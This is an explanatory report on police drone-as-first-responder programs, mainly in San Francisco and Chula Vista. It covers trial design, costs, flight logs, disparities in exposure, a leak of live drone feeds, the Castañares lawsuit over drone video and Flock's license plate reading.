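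### The San Francisco trial

San Francisco's police planned a trial for the calls that usually wait longest for a response. Carolyn Coles, who works for the department, registered the plan as *Trial Phoenix* (Coles, 2026) with the American Economic Association's registry of randomized trials in March. The department is therefore evaluating its own program.

In one police district, officials chose types of minor calls that a drone might be able to handle. For each such call, the drone pilot flips a coin to decide whether to send one. A second district gets no drones and serves as a control. Coles planned to compare calls that got a drone, calls in the same district that did not, and similar calls in the control district.

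The coin flip makes the first two groups alike on average, which avoids the problem in the hypothetical example of the 25 saved trips. If a fifth of the calls without a drone end before an officer arrives, a fifth of the calls with one would probably have ended that way anyway, so the difference between the groups is the drone's effect.

The study includes a control district because drones may also speed up responses to calls they don't handle. If a drone handles a noise complaint, an officer can get to the next call sooner, even if that call was randomly assigned not to get a drone. Comparing only calls within the drone district would then understate the benefit. The control district doesn't get this help, so it offers a separate comparison. But commanders chose both districts for practical reasons, from four with many minor calls, and any difference in staffing or crime between them over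 the summer could look like an effect of the drones. With only one district in each group, more data on individual calls can't rule that out.

The coin also has a weakness, because pilots flip it themselves and can flip again, or send a drone anyway, if they think a call badly needs one. Coles planned a tracking document to record which calls got drones. It would be safer to have a computer make the choice and log it before the pilot sees the result.

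Coles expected about 2,500 calls a month in the drone district and 2,200 in the control district, for three months. If all 2,500 were eligible and half got a drone, pilots would fly to more than 40 minor calls a day in a single district. DroneXL (2026) counted only 39 flights in all of Los Angeles on April 15, so the real number may be much lower. At the planned size, though, the trial would randomly assign 3,750 calls to get a drone and 3,750 to go without, enough to measure common outcomes well. For an outcome that occurs in one in five calls, the margin of error on the difference between the two groups would be about two percentage points.

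The main outcomes are the time from the call until the police clear it, the time from dispatch to arrival, and how the call ends. The first is the most useful because, for minor calls, most of that time is often the wait for a dispatcher to find a free car. Coles also planned to study officers' safety by comparing the types of calls in which officers are injured with those the drones took over. Three months of minor calls will probably include too few injuries to show much about safety.

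The drone flights were scheduled to run from May 18 to August 31, 2026. The registry entry of April 1 described the trial as in development. No results appear to be public, and it isn't clear that the trial took place as planned.

### Use of force, workload and crime

#### Use of force

Mourtgos thinks drones could reduce the use of force by showing officers where a suspect is before they arrive. CJTTEC similarly argues that drones could help officers tell a gun from a cell phone. The case of the Chula Vista man with the gun-shaped lighter shows that this can happen. But drones could also lead to more confrontations by finding people who would otherwise have got away. An operator could also mistake a phone for a gun and make officers tense.

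No published study settles which happens more often. A single department would struggle to settle it because officers rarely use force. If they used it on one in 200 calls, a trial the size of Montgomery County's would include about three cases. Even if drones halved the rate, the difference could easily be due to chance. A convincing study would need many departments or several years of data, and would have to count threats and injuries the same way everywhere.

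#### Officers' workload

The Montgomery County results suggest that drones save some trips, but they don't show how much staff time is saved after subtracting the hours spent running the drones. A sworn officer who watches a screen for a ten-hour shift isn't available for patrol. If two people spend that shift closing three calls that would each have taken two officers half an hour, the department has used 20 hours to save 3. Drones do other useful things during those hours, so this calculation doesn't settle whether the program is worthwhile, but it does show that the number of calls cleared isn't a measure of hours saved.

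#### Crime and arrests

Skydio says that San Francisco's drones and real-time investigation center "helped deliver" a 30 percent drop in crime in 2025, along with more than 500 arrests since 2024. The drones may well have contributed to some of the arrests. The drop in crime is much weaker evidence of their effect, because Skydio compares San Francisco only with its own past, and other changes in the city could have contributed. The center also uses cameras and data that don't come from the drones.

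A critical analysis of the same city also has problems. In *Drone as First Responder Policy Review & Recommendations* (2026), written for an oversight board in Berkeley, California, Imaan Maftah of UC Berkeley's Criminal Law & Justice Center examined clearance rates, the shares of reported crimes that police solve. Maftah compared the change from 2023 to 2024 with the change from 2024 to 2025. For robbery, assault and burglary, which drew many drone flights, the later change was better by an average of 0.6 percentage points. For rape, arson and larceny, which drew few or none, it was better by 5.9 points.

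Maftah cites this as evidence against the Berkeley police's claims, while noting that the comparison is descriptive and can't show cause. The result depends entirely on arson, whose clearance rate rose from 9.2 to 27.1 percent. Without arson, the low-drone group's average is 0.9 points worse, and the high-drone group does better. Neither version is a good test, and the "pre-drone" change also includes some months with drones, because they began flying in 2024.

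Older research gives reason to doubt that speed alone will solve many crimes. In the 1970s, researchers in Kansas City found that a fast police response did little to improve the chance of an arrest in most cases, because victims discovered the crime too late or waited before calling. A later study in four more cities had similar results. A drone launched during the 911 call can't make up for time lost before it. It should help most with crimes in progress, such as a robbery that a witness reports immediately. A study that separated those calls from the rest would be more useful than another citywide crime figure.

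### What the programs cost

Axon told shareholders that DFR and defenses against drones were among its fastest-growing categories, according to DroneXL. That doesn't show how much revenue they bring in, and city contracts are a better guide to what departments spend.

CBS News' *LAPD receives $2.1 million donation to expand drone program* reports that a police charity's donation and a $1.8 million retail theft grant will cover the Los Angeles police's three-year Skydio contract for equipment, warranty and service. The purchase includes 24 drones and docking stations, according to *LAPD on Track to Launch Drone as First Responder Program* (2026). The total of $3.9 million comes to $1.3 million a year, or about $54,000 a year per drone. At 39 flights a day, that is about $90 a flight, excluding staff pay. The charity's donation also lets the city wait until the contract ends to decide whether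 the program is worth funding itself.

Newport Beach, a much smaller California city than Los Angeles, approved a $4.5 million Skydio expansion, more than Los Angeles is paying (*Calif. City Approves $4.5M Expansion of Police Drone Program*, 2026). These totals are hard to compare without knowing the length of each contract and the number of drones it covers.

In Peoria, Illinois, a proposed five-year contract with Axon covered drones and other police technology for nearly $13.8 million, or almost $2.8 million a year (Packowitz, 2026, *Peoria to consider spending millions for drones, other crime-fighting technology*). The city council was due to consider it in late October. A council needs a separate price for the drones to judge whether they are worth buying, but a company selling a package has little reason to volunteer one.

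Berkeley's proposal shows more of the individual costs. Maftah lists these from the police department's own statement:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| First drones | $44,500 |
| DFR lease, first year | $100,000 |
| Dock installation | $15,000 |
| Training for 12 pilots | $72,000 |
| DFR lease and radar, each later year | $277,000 |

If the higher lease starts in the second year, the first five years cost about $1.34 million. According to Maftah, that leaves out mobile data connections, video storage and the replacement drones the city would need after three or four years. DJI makes three of the four proposed models, and these were affected when federal regulators put foreign-made drones on a national security list in December 2025. The city might have to replace them early with more expensive American ones.

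Crashes add to replacement costs. DroneXL reports two crashes in more than 3,500 flights in Los Angeles, or about one per 1,750. Because this rate is based on only two crashes, the true rate could be several times higher or lower.

#### Staff

Salaries can easily exceed the cost of the equipment. Staffing one drone desk around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 full-time employees before vacations and sick leave. If each employee costs the city $150,000 a year with benefits, one desk costs $630,000 a year. A program that needs both a pilot and a second person to study the video spends twice that on staff, nearly as much as the annual equipment contract in Los Angeles. Docks remove the need to pay people on the roof, and letting one pilot watch several drones could save more.

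Chula Vista's police first tried to run their drone program with existing staff. That failed, according to Maftah, and the city council approved $1.5 million a year. Drones saved roughly 920 officer trips in 2023, which works out to about $1,600 per trip at that budget. If each trip would have occupied two officers for an hour, at $100 an hour each, the time saved would be worth $184,000, about an eighth of the program's cost. Chula Vista may answer more calls now than in 2023, but it would need to answer many times more for the savings in officer time to cover the cost. The main justification for the program therefore has to be the information officers get before they arrive, which nobody has reliably valued.

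### Comparing drones with patrol cars and helicopters

Comparing the price of a drone flight with that of a patrol car's trip is misleading because a drone can't take a statement, give first aid or arrest anyone. In Montgomery County, about four in five drone deployments still needed an officer. A city would do better to compare what it could get for the same money. $1.5 million a year could pay for drones, more patrol officers, or more dispatchers, who might reduce the time calls wait.

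Drones compete with helicopters more directly, since both film from above and follow suspects. Skydio calls the cost of a drone flight "negligible in comparison", which is believable for a single flight over a nearby street. But a helicopter can chase a car across a county and carry people, while Skydio says a drone's average flight lasts 30 to 40 minutes. A fair comparison would use the cost of finishing the same job, including any replacement drones.

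Los Angeles has 17 helicopters and could save a great deal if drones took over some of their work, but Skydio's account of how departments use drones suggests that most drone flights would be new. Skydio writes that few agencies can easily get a helicopter, and that those with drones let officers call for air support whenever they want it. A new drone flight costs less than a helicopter flight, but Los Angeles will save money only if it flies its helicopters for fewer hours or retires some of them.

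## What flight logs show about where drones go and why

Reporters and residents can use transparency portals, the public lists of police drone flights, to check where drones went and why police said they sent them, but they can learn much less about what the drones filmed.

The United States has no national register of police drone flights, and no law requires one. The closest substitute is the *Law Enforcement Drone Flight Log* (2026), which the crime data firm AH Datalytics compiles from the separate portals. On September 3, 2026, it contained 294,652 flights by 182 agencies in 32 states. The number of agencies is consistent with the estimate of a few hundred DFR programs, although some of these agencies may only launch drones from patrol cars.

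### What a portal records and leaves out

AH Datalytics' *Chula Vista Police, CA* is a copy of that city's flight log. Each entry has a date and time, and usually a reason, a case number and a rough address. On August 31, 2026, for example, the police flew a drone to the 300 block of Park Way at 9:21 a.m. because of an "armed person". The city's own portal also maps each flight's path.

Other portals publish different details because each software company makes its own selection, according to AH Datalytics' *About the data*. The 68 agencies on Flock Safety's portal provide the most detail, including the type and priority of each call. Chula Vista's portal, which runs on AirData software, has no flight durations. San Francisco gives the date of a flight but not the time.

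Agencies also decide which flights to publish. AH Datalytics' *Dallas Police Department, TX* lists only 26 flights, from May to August 2026, with a median length of 1.7 minutes. It covers only Skydio drones, so it doesn't show how much the city's police fly drones overall.

The reason logged for a flight can also be too vague to explain why police sent the drone. In the Hayward Police Department's *Flight Logs* (2026), from a city near San Francisco, the entries for most of March give reasons such as "Public Safety" and "Probable Cause of a Felony". On March 31, the police began entering "Drone as a First Responder", which is the name of the program. The next day, they listed flights to four different places under one case number, all with that same reason.

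Neither city's log shows where the camera pointed, when it was recording or whether the police kept the video. The Marshall Project (2023) noted that Chula Vista publishes flight paths and the reasons for calls but withholds the footage, which a local publisher has sued to obtain.

Police hold more data than they publish. AirData's *Drone Fleet Management Software*, a product page, says its software automatically records the pilot's identity, the drone's serial number and its GPS coordinates, with "no manual entry required". But staff in Chula Vista still enter some information by hand, and the Chula Vista Police Department's *Drone Program* page warns that this information may differ from the actual flight. One case number in the log covers a "traffic hazard" and, three and a half hours later, a "subject causing a disturbance" on the same road. This could be one long incident or a typing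 error.

### WIRED's map of Chula Vista

In June 2024, the magazine WIRED published an analysis of about 10,000 Chula Vista flights between July 2021 and September 2023. Axios' *Chula Vista is pioneering police drones* (2024) and DroneXL (2024) reported its main findings.

WIRED worked with more than 22 million coordinates, or about 2,200 per flight. An analyst can lay such coordinates over a census map to see which blocks a drone crossed. An analyst who knows the time between coordinates can also calculate how long the drone spent above a block by counting the points inside it.

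The average flight passed over 13 census blocks, potentially exposing about 4,700 residents. Drones flew more often over the city's poorer, largely immigrant west side than over the east. About one flight in ten had no stated purpose, and WIRED couldn't link those flights to 911 calls.

These figures allow a rough estimate for the average resident. With 277,000 people in the city, the number of times a drone passed over each of them was about

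10,000 × 4,700 / 277,000 ≈ 170

The figure works out to once every five days over 27 months. It counts people by where they live, so many of them would have been indoors or at work. Verónica Marquez, a teacher in Chula Vista, told CalMatters (2024) that drones had flown over her home or within two blocks of it at least 15 times in six months. The reasons for the flights ranged from "unknown" problems to assault with a deadly weapon. At about one flight every 12 days, her experience was probably not unusual.

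Axios wrote that poorer residents end up in the footage "far more often" than wealthier ones. That is likely, but flight paths can't prove it, because a drone may fly over a house with its camera pointed elsewhere.

### Do the drones just follow the calls?

The police explain the difference by pointing to higher crime rates on the west side. Their own figures give this reply a good deal of support. According to Chula Vista Police Department, the west makes up roughly 30 percent of the city's area but produces about 70 percent of its priority calls. The number of priority calls per square mile is therefore higher in the west by a factor of

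(70 / 30) / (30 / 70) ≈ 5.4

If operators sent drones to the same share of priority calls everywhere, the west would still get more than five times as many flights per square mile. The difference per resident would be smaller, because the west is more densely populated.

Neither Axios nor DroneXL mentions adjusting for the number of calls, so the east-west gap they report is good evidence that the west gets more drones but weak evidence that operators treat the west differently.

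A simple test would compare the west's share of flights with its share of calls. If 70 percent of flights went there, matching its share of calls, the number of calls could explain the whole gap. If 85 percent did, a call in the west would have been about 2.4 times as likely to get a drone as a call in the east. That difference could still have an innocent cause, such as more serious calls in the west, so the comparison should match calls by type and time of day.

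Launch site locations and operators' choices might also help explain where the drones flew, but both would need checking. The first two launch sites were in the west of the city, and the police did not have sites covering all of it until November 2021, four months into the period WIRED studied. Operators decide for themselves when to launch, according to Government Technology.

Adjusting for 911 calls would also leave out the people who live between the launch site and the scene. People who live near a police rooftop where drones often launch will have them overhead whether or not anyone on their block ever calls 911. If most calls come from the west and most flights start there, most of the people under the flight paths will live there too.

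The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Adjusting for calls would help show whether operators favor one part of the city, but it wouldn't change how often police cameras fly over families in the west, who may never have asked for them. People in the west also get more of whatever help the drones provide.

### Passing over a house and watching it

A drone spends most of its flight at the scene of the call, although most of the people it flies over live along the route. The average flight in AH Datalytics' collection lasts about 15 minutes. If the call is one mile away, a drone flying at 36 miles per hour needs 1 minute 40 seconds each way. With blocks 400 feet long, it crosses about 13 of them and spends roughly 15 seconds over each, counting both directions. That leaves almost 12 minutes over the block where the call came from, nearly 50 times as long as over each block on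 the way.

A map of how many flights crossed each block looks very different from a map of how many seconds drones spent over it. The first highlights blocks near launch sites, where drones may only have been passing by, while the second highlights places where drones hovered. The argument that drones follow calls works best for the second map, since a call usually determines where a drone hovers.

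Whether a drone passing overhead is intrusive depends mainly on its camera. DroneXL reports that Chula Vista's police department trains its operators to record throughout each flight. According to Government Technology, the department began tilting the camera up to the horizon on return flights. Oceanside police told inewsource that they point their cameras toward the sky on the way to a call.

The sky is the better choice for privacy. A level camera still sees some ground, starting at a distance of

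d = h / tan(v / 2)

where h is the drone's height and v is the camera's vertical field of view. At 200 feet, with a 40-degree view, d is about 550 feet. The camera misses the houses directly below but can still film yards farther ahead, at a shallow angle. Tilting it up by more than 20 degrees takes level ground out of the picture entirely.

Chula Vista police sergeant Anthony Molina told Government Technology that residents used to call to ask why a drone had been over their yard. The police could answer that it was on its way to a robbery and that its camera was pointed at the mall. The public flight path can confirm the drone's route to the robbery, but only the video or a record of the camera's angle could confirm where the camera was pointed.

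### Flights with no stated reason

The share of unexplained flights has stayed close to the one in ten that WIRED reported. In AH Datalytics' copy of the log, which runs from April 2021 to September 2, 2026, about 2,100 of the 24,348 flights (8.6 percent) have no case number.

Many of the flights logged without a reason may be equipment tests, training or missions whose details nobody had entered yet. Of the 50 latest flights, 11 list only an address, with no reason or case number. Four of the 11 are at 315 Fourth Avenue, which is police headquarters. The other seven are at 330 Moss Street, and Governing reported that the department's second launch site was on a hospital at Moss Street and Third Avenue.

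Some of the flights logged without a reason were probably real missions. At 3:19 p.m. on August 31, the log lists one drone on a vehicle pursuit and another at Moss Street with no reason given. The second may have joined the pursuit. Flight paths could help distinguish missions from tests, because a test flight would normally stay near the roof, while a drone on a mission would fly away from it.

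The police sometimes withhold the reason for a flight. CBS 8, a San Diego television station, obtained records of 8,883 Chula Vista flights from January 2022 to mid-February 2024. The police labeled 11 percent of them "protected call type" and declined to explain the label, citing the lawsuit over the footage. The label can't cover every serious or sensitive crime, since the police disclosed flights for homicide and prostitution. It might cover mental health and domestic violence calls, which together make up 11 percent of the flights in Government Technology's analysis, though the match could be a coincidence.

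WIRED's Dhruv Mehrotra also asked the police for records of any internal investigations into drone misuse. *CVPD* (Mehrotra 2023), a published exchange of letters, shows that the police extended their own deadline six times and replied after almost three months that they had no such records. That could mean that nobody had misused a drone or that the department had not investigated. Without access to the video, an outsider has little chance of finding misuse that the department missed.

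### What the calls are about

Government Technology found that disturbances involving a person made up nearly 12 percent of Chula Vista's drone dispatches. Mental health evaluations made up 6 percent, domestic violence 5 percent, and welfare checks and reports of a person down 3 percent each. These five categories account for about 29 percent of dispatches, and the rest are spread across many smaller categories. Government Technology gives no combined share for violent crime and no separate shares for homelessness or noise.

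The latest entries in the log give some idea of the rest. Of the 39 flights with a stated reason between August 28 and September 2, 2026, six were for assault, robbery, carjacking or an armed person. Another six were for suspicious people, vehicles or circumstances, four were for disturbances, and one was for a mental health evaluation. None was for noise, although Axios reported that the drones had answered noise complaints. One entry reads "LPR", which probably means a license plate reader, rather than a 911 call, prompted the flight.

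None of the 39 entries mentions homelessness, but the police might log a complaint about a person sleeping outside a shop as a "disturbance" or a "suspicious person". DroneXL reported that homeless people in Chula Vista felt targeted by the drones, but this log isn't enough to tell whether they were.

Disturbances look much more common in older figures, which come from Governing, the police department's 2020 account and Western City, a magazine for California city officials.

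| Source | Flights or calls covered | Disturbance | Domestic violence | Mental health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governing | First 1,509 calls | 36% | 21% | 15% |
| Chula Vista Police Department | About 2,500 calls, to 2020 | 37% | – | 16% |
| Western City | First three years | 27% | 14% | – |
| CBS 8 | 8,883 flights, 2022 to February 2024 | 17% | – | – |
| Government Technology | More than 20,000 calls, to 2024 | 12% | 5% | 6% |

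Part of this decline is probably real, since Molina said that the police had cut back on some types of calls because of privacy concerns. But Governing's figures for the five most common types, which also include traffic collisions and assaults, add up to 99 percent. That would leave almost nothing for burglaries, robberies and fires, so the figures are probably percentages of the calls in those five types, not of all calls.

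The police have also changed their labels, moving away from "unknown problem". Some residents took this to mean something minor, although it can mean that a caller is screaming and not answering questions. The new labels are clearer, but the change makes comparisons between years less reliable.

The outcome codes are also hard to interpret. In CBS 8's records, only 21 flights ended in an arrest or citation, but the police say drones contributed to thousands of arrests. Two-thirds of the flights were to assist officers, so the police may have recorded most of those arrests under the officers' names.

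### San Diego County and San Francisco

In January 2026, inewsource found that almost every law enforcement agency in San Diego County had drones, but only Chula Vista, El Cajon and Oceanside ran drone as first responder (DFR) programs. Oceanside's drones responded to about 20 to 30 calls a week, mostly about crimes.

San Diego's police owned more drones than Chula Vista's, 43 to 36, but used them far less. San Diego reported 110 operations in the year to June 2025, while Chula Vista logged 346 flights in a recent 30-day period. Most of San Diego's operations were to support SWAT teams and other high-risk work or to search for suspects. Others were to monitor public events, including Comic-Con, the Pride parade and a golf tournament.

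The number of flights doesn't show how many people end up on camera, because one flight over a parade can film more people than dozens of flights to burglaries. Chula Vista's police say they don't use DFR drones for "proactive patrol or general surveillance", but since 2025 they have flown them at the city's amphitheater to protect concertgoers. A log entry with an address and a reason wouldn't show whether the camera stayed on one incident or swept across the crowd.

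San Francisco's program is growing much faster than Chula Vista's, which has flown about 11 times a day since 2022. In *A look at SFPD's new drone program*, Melendez and Myers (2026) analyzed the flight logs for the television station ABC7 and found that monthly flights rose from dozens in mid-2024 to more than 100 by spring 2025 and more than 600 in February 2026. The police accepted a $9.4 million donation in June 2025 to expand the program and add 10 takeoff sites, according to Axios' *How San Francisco police use AI-powered drones* (2025).

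In San Francisco, stolen vehicles were the most common reason for a flight, followed by robbery, burglary, a person with a gun and auto burglary. Police there thus seem to use drones more to chase suspects and less to check on people than police in Chula Vista do. This difference affects bystanders, because a drone following a stolen vehicle films people on whatever streets the driver takes. ABC7 watched an operator follow a stolen van for several blocks until the driver parked and undercover officers moved in.

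The flights were concentrated in three neighborhoods, the Mission, South of Market and the Tenderloin. Melendez and Myers don't compare the number of flights with the number of calls or reported crimes, so their analysis leaves open the same question as WIRED's. There were also 274 training flights in January 2026, and counting them as responses would badly overstate how often the police sent drones to incidents.

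The city began publishing the logs as open data in July 2026, which made them easier to analyze. In November, Bultman (2026) reported in *Police Drone Data Reveals Lack of Transparency, Privacy Concerns* that the records were still vague and had gaps. The city's Police Commission was then working on a more permissive drone policy.

### What a log would need to settle the dispute

Chula Vista publishes more than most departments, and its log still can't answer the main questions about unequal exposure.

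| Question | Information needed | In Chula Vista's public log |
|---|---|---|
| Do operators favor one part of the city? | Every call a drone could have answered, including those that got none | Only calls with a drone |
| Did the drone pass over a home or watch it? | Times of arrival at the scene and departure from it | The path, but no durations |
| What could the camera see? | The camera's angle and zoom throughout the flight | No |
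| What did the police keep? | Recording times and a deletion date | No |
| Why did the drone fly? | A reason for every flight, including tests and training | A case number for 91 percent |

The first item would help most in testing the police's reply, because researchers could compare similar calls from the east and west and see which ones got a drone. The camera's angle should be easy to add, since many drones already store it with their flight data. If departments numbered every flight in order, readers could notice if any were left out.

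A more detailed log could also harm the people who call for help. If it listed an exact time and address next to "domestic violence," neighbors could identify the victim, or an abuser could learn that someone had called the police. Departments could keep publishing only the block and give an independent auditor the full records, including a random sample of the video. The auditor could report how often cameras recorded homes unrelated to the call, without identifying them.

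## What leaked and disclosed footage shows

For about six months, anyone with the right web address could watch live video from five San Francisco police drones. Two security researchers, Sam Curry and Maik Robert, found the address in June 2026 while exploring Skydio's public web infrastructure, DroneXL (2026) reported. They recorded the feeds for about two days and told Skydio, which alerted the police. The link then stopped working. The researchers gave a copy of the recordings to the magazine WIRED, which published its story on July 13.

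In KQED's radio discussion *Drones, Plate Readers, and AI Facial Recognition* (2026), WIRED's Andy Greenberg said the researchers recorded about 40 hours of video. An ACLU analyst who watched the flights for WIRED put the total at 48 hours. Both said that only about three hours showed drones in flight. If each flight lasted 15 minutes, roughly the national average, that is about a dozen flights. The feeds also included thermal images, the drones' positions, and the names and email addresses of six police pilots.

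### What the San Francisco drones filmed

Some drones followed cars for 10 to 15 minutes although the people inside had no apparent connection to a crime. Police logged the reason for one of these flights as a suspicious person in a vehicle. The drone followed two men as they drove around the city and stopped halfway into a driveway. Its camera zoomed in through the open sunroof until the passenger's lap and phone screen were visible. After the driver parked and took a basketball out of the trunk, the two men headed for the courts and the drone flew back.

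The ACLU analyst admitted starting to find the men's movements suspicious too. A drone operator has the same problem, because each flight starts with a reason to suspect someone and the view from above leaves out most of the context. A San Francisco prosecution based on drone surveillance may be an example. Pho (2026), in *Handshake, not a drug deal?*, reported that the case collapsed the same summer, after the defendant had spent four days in jail. The defense attorney said that police had mistaken a handshake for a drug sale.

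Other videos showed arrests from several angles, and officers talking to people inside their homes. The analyst could make out furniture and a Persian carpet through apartment windows. All the flights took place in daylight, and lit rooms would be easier to see into at night.

Nobody in the videos looked up at the drones. They generally flew at 300 to 400 feet, according to WIRED's Dhruv Mehrotra, and are fairly quiet. He considers their quietness the main difference from police helicopters, because people who hear a helicopter know it may be watching them.

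Many of the flights didn't seem to achieve anything. Drones flew around an area and returned, or hovered where officers had already arrived. The analyst acknowledged that a few were training flights and that finding nothing can save officers a trip, but didn't say how many flights were useful.

#### The department's explanation

The police said that only law enforcement was meant to have the link. They said outsiders had "improperly obtained" it, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *SFPD drone livestreams exposed operations online for months, investigation shows* (2026). They also said they had since tightened their sharing rules and had no information that anyone besides the researchers had watched. The last point is not very reassuring, because the department had failed to notice the open link for six months.

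Skydio replied that its customers choose which drones a link shows, how long it works and whether viewers need a PIN. Anyone with this link could watch, so a PIN or an earlier expiry date would probably have prevented the leak.

The police also told ABC7 San Francisco that they may use drones only for active criminal investigations, vehicle pursuits and training. The flight logs fit these categories loosely. For example, the police logged a flight to check on somebody's well-being as a "Criminal Investigation".

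### The lawsuit over Chula Vista's video

Arturo Castañares, who publishes the newspaper La Prensa San Diego, spent four years trying to get drone video through the courts. In April 2021 he asked Chula Vista's police for all their drone video from the previous month, except anything tied to an ongoing investigation. The city gave him flight records and other documents but no video.

In *Castañares v. Superior Court* (2023), a California Court of Appeal case, the city of Chula Vista argued that all its police drone video counted as records of investigations, which California agencies may withhold. The city said police treat every 911 call as a possible crime until they know otherwise, because even a brush fire could be arson.

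The city also objected to the cost. March's flights had produced almost 92 hours of video, and a technician needs about 20 hours to redact one hour of it. The total was

91.7 × 20 ≈ 1,833 hours

or 229 workdays. In the City of Chula Vista's *Statement on the Matter of Arturo Castañares* (2025), officials added that once the city releases a record to one person, it has to give it to anyone who asks. A burglar could therefore get the same video of a backyard as a journalist.

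These concerns are reasonable, but they also support much of what critics say about the drones. If it would take a full-time employee most of a year to hide the faces, license plates and backyards in one month of video, the drones must film a great deal of private life. The California Court of Appeal agreed that the video "implicates serious privacy concerns".

#### Which videos police may withhold

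In December 2023 the court rejected the city's claim that all drone video is exempt from disclosure. Police have to consider separately why they sent the drone on each flight. They don't have to watch every video, because call logs may be enough.

The court contrasted drone video with license plate scans, which California's Supreme Court had already ruled are not records of investigations. A fixed reader scans every car that passes, but an officer decides to send a drone to a particular call, so drone video is easier to withhold than plate scans.

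The table below combines the court's test, the city's sorting of the March 2021 videos, and the trial judge's final order. The numbers come from *LPSD Publisher Wins Lawsuit Over Police Drone Videos* (2025) and *CV Ordered to Pay $500K to LPSD Lawyers in Drone Case*, both published by La Prensa San Diego, the winning side in the lawsuit.

| Purpose of the flight | Example | May police withhold the video? | Videos | Released |
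|---|---|---|---|---|
| An investigation with a case file | A call that received a case number | Yes | 298 | 0 |
| A check for a possible crime, with no case file | A suspected break-in | Yes | 51 | 18 |
| Finding out what help is needed | A water leak or a stranded driver | Only if the public interest in secrecy clearly outweighs disclosure | 7 | 7 |

*The later La Prensa article gives 57 videos, not 51, in the middle row.*

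The judge released 18 videos from the middle row after watching them and deciding that they did not show investigations. In one of the 25 released videos, a drone looks for a reported car fire and finds nothing. In another, a drone searches a highway for a crashed Jeep that isn't there.

California's Supreme Court refused to hear the city's appeal in April 2024, according to the law firm BBK, and refused again in August 2025. The city then had to pay Castañares's lawyers $499,114. It had spent about $400,000 on its own legal costs by December 2023, so the dispute cost at least $36,000 for each video released.

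#### What it means for other requests

Police in California can no longer refuse a request for drone video just because a drone recorded it. LCW, another law firm, advised police agencies to prepare for "similarly sweeping requests". The ruling also weakens the cost argument, since an agency can count only the video it isn't otherwise entitled to withhold. By Chula Vista's own estimate, redacting 25 of the 356 videos would take about

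229 × 25 / 356 ≈ 16 workdays

But the police still withheld 93 percent of the videos. The ruling is most useful for getting video of flights where nobody suspected a crime, which shows little about how police watch suspects. The public learned of the flight that filmed the two basketball players only because of the leak. If someone in California asked for that video, the police could probably withhold it, because they had sent the drone to check on a suspicious person.

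The court also did not decide whether police must release video of the drone's flight to and from an investigation. That footage would best show what the cameras record of people unrelated to the call.

### Where the camera points on the way

Departments try to protect the privacy of people under a drone's flight path by having pilots stop recording during the trip, keep the camera level or point it at the sky. The California Court of Appeal reasoned that Chula Vista's drones, which record on the way to a call, would sometimes film pool parties and sunbathers.

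In San Francisco's leak, the researchers found a live stream, so a rule against recording wouldn't have stopped them from seeing the windows and roofs.

Keeping the camera level protects privacy better in a suburb than among tall buildings. At 300 feet, a drone is about as high as the 25th floor, so a level camera can point straight into an apartment tower. The ACLU analyst argues that the leaked video "destroys the argument" that a forward-facing camera protects privacy. That is convincing for downtown San Francisco, though it isn't clear how consistently the pilots kept their cameras level.

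Pointing the camera at the sky until the drone arrives would protect people from live viewing and recording. The Skydio X10's navigation cameras could still detect obstacles, but the pilot would lose the main camera's view ahead.

### After the flight

Saved drone video is a police record, and departments can store, share and analyze it like video from other cameras. Skydio stresses that its drones collect much less than a network of fixed cameras. In *Privacy, Surveillance, Intelligence, and Transparency in Public Safety Technology*, the company says its drones gather data only when a named pilot launches one, and record only when policy allows. The distinction is fair, although Skydio is comparing its own product with a competitor's.

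How long police keep the video depends on local rules and contracts. The San Francisco Police Department's drone order, *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Operations* (June 2026), limits retention of "public footage" to 30 days. It also lets the program's manager share footage with "relevant partner agencies" when laws, court orders or agreements between agencies permit. Finding out who might receive a video therefore requires reading those agreements too.

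Flock Safety deletes all customer data, including drone video, after 30 days unless the customer's contract sets another period. In August 2026, it announced a shorter default of seven days for license plate data. Agencies can choose a different period, and a feature called Evidence Mode preserves data when an officer links a search to a case number. The ACLU, which recommends 48 hours, said the change could be a step in the right direction. Its main question was whether Evidence Mode would save only likely evidence or everything an officer searched.

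Short retention periods limit the damage when someone gets into stored files. The ABA Journal described an earlier leak of police helicopter video, some of it from Dallas and much of it time-stamped 2019. Deleting old video would have kept much of the footage out of that leak, but it would not have protected live video like San Francisco's.

### From a video frame to a license plate record

Flock Safety announced in fall 2025 that its drones could read license plates in flight. Flock Safety's *Flock Aerodome Software Updates* (2025) describes the main steps:

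1. The operator zooms in on a plate. The drone can also follow the car by itself to get a clear view.
2. Software turns the picture of the plate into text.
3. It compares the text with the agency's "hotlists", which can include stolen cars and vehicles linked to missing people.
4. If the plate matches, the operator gets an alert without having to pause the flight.
5. The information passes into Flock's wider system, which also holds data from its roadside cameras.

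Plate readers usually store the time and place with each plate, and many also record the car's make, model and color, or details such as dents and bumper stickers. An officer can then search for a car without knowing which camera recorded it. Other agencies may also be able to search these records, depending on the department's sharing settings.

Flock doesn't explain what happens to plates that don't match a list. It describes information entering the system only after a match, but a roadside reader normally saves every plate it scans.

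EFF warns that drones could soon record every car in their flight path. Flock's description is narrower, because the operator has to zoom in first. There is a physical reason for this. Suppose a camera has an image 3,840 pixels wide and a 60-degree view, and the car is 400 feet away. The image covers a width of

2 × 400 × tan(30°) ≈ 462 feet

or about eight pixels per foot. A US license plate is a foot wide, which leaves roughly one pixel for each character. With tenfold zoom, each character gets about ten pixels across, but the camera then sees only a small part of the street. A drone directly above a car can't see the plate at all. Reading every plate along a route would therefore take a much sharper camera, or software that zoomed in on one car after another.

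#### Which departments use it

No public list shows which police departments have turned on license plate reading on their Flock drones. Law360 counted 85 departments with Flock drone contracts, but that is closer to an upper limit than an estimate of how many used the feature in early 2026, since EFF found in 2025 that some Flock drones weren't reading plates. EFF named only Redondo Beach, California, as planning to turn the feature on.

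Easy Reader, a local newspaper, reported that a drone in Redondo Beach has since confirmed a suspected drunk driver's plate before officers arrived. The operator could have read the plate from the screen, so this doesn't show whether the plate-reading software was on. Stocktonia (2026) reported that Stockton, California, approved Flock drones in 2026 to work alongside about 120 of the company's plate readers. The purchase alone doesn't show that the drones read plates either.

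City officials may not know whether they have approved the feature. Berkeley's Police Accountability Board warned in *Police Accountability Board Recommendations to Council* (2026) that Flock's proposed contract would let the company upgrade its platform without the city's consent. The board wanted Flock to get written permission before changing any feature that affects access to data.

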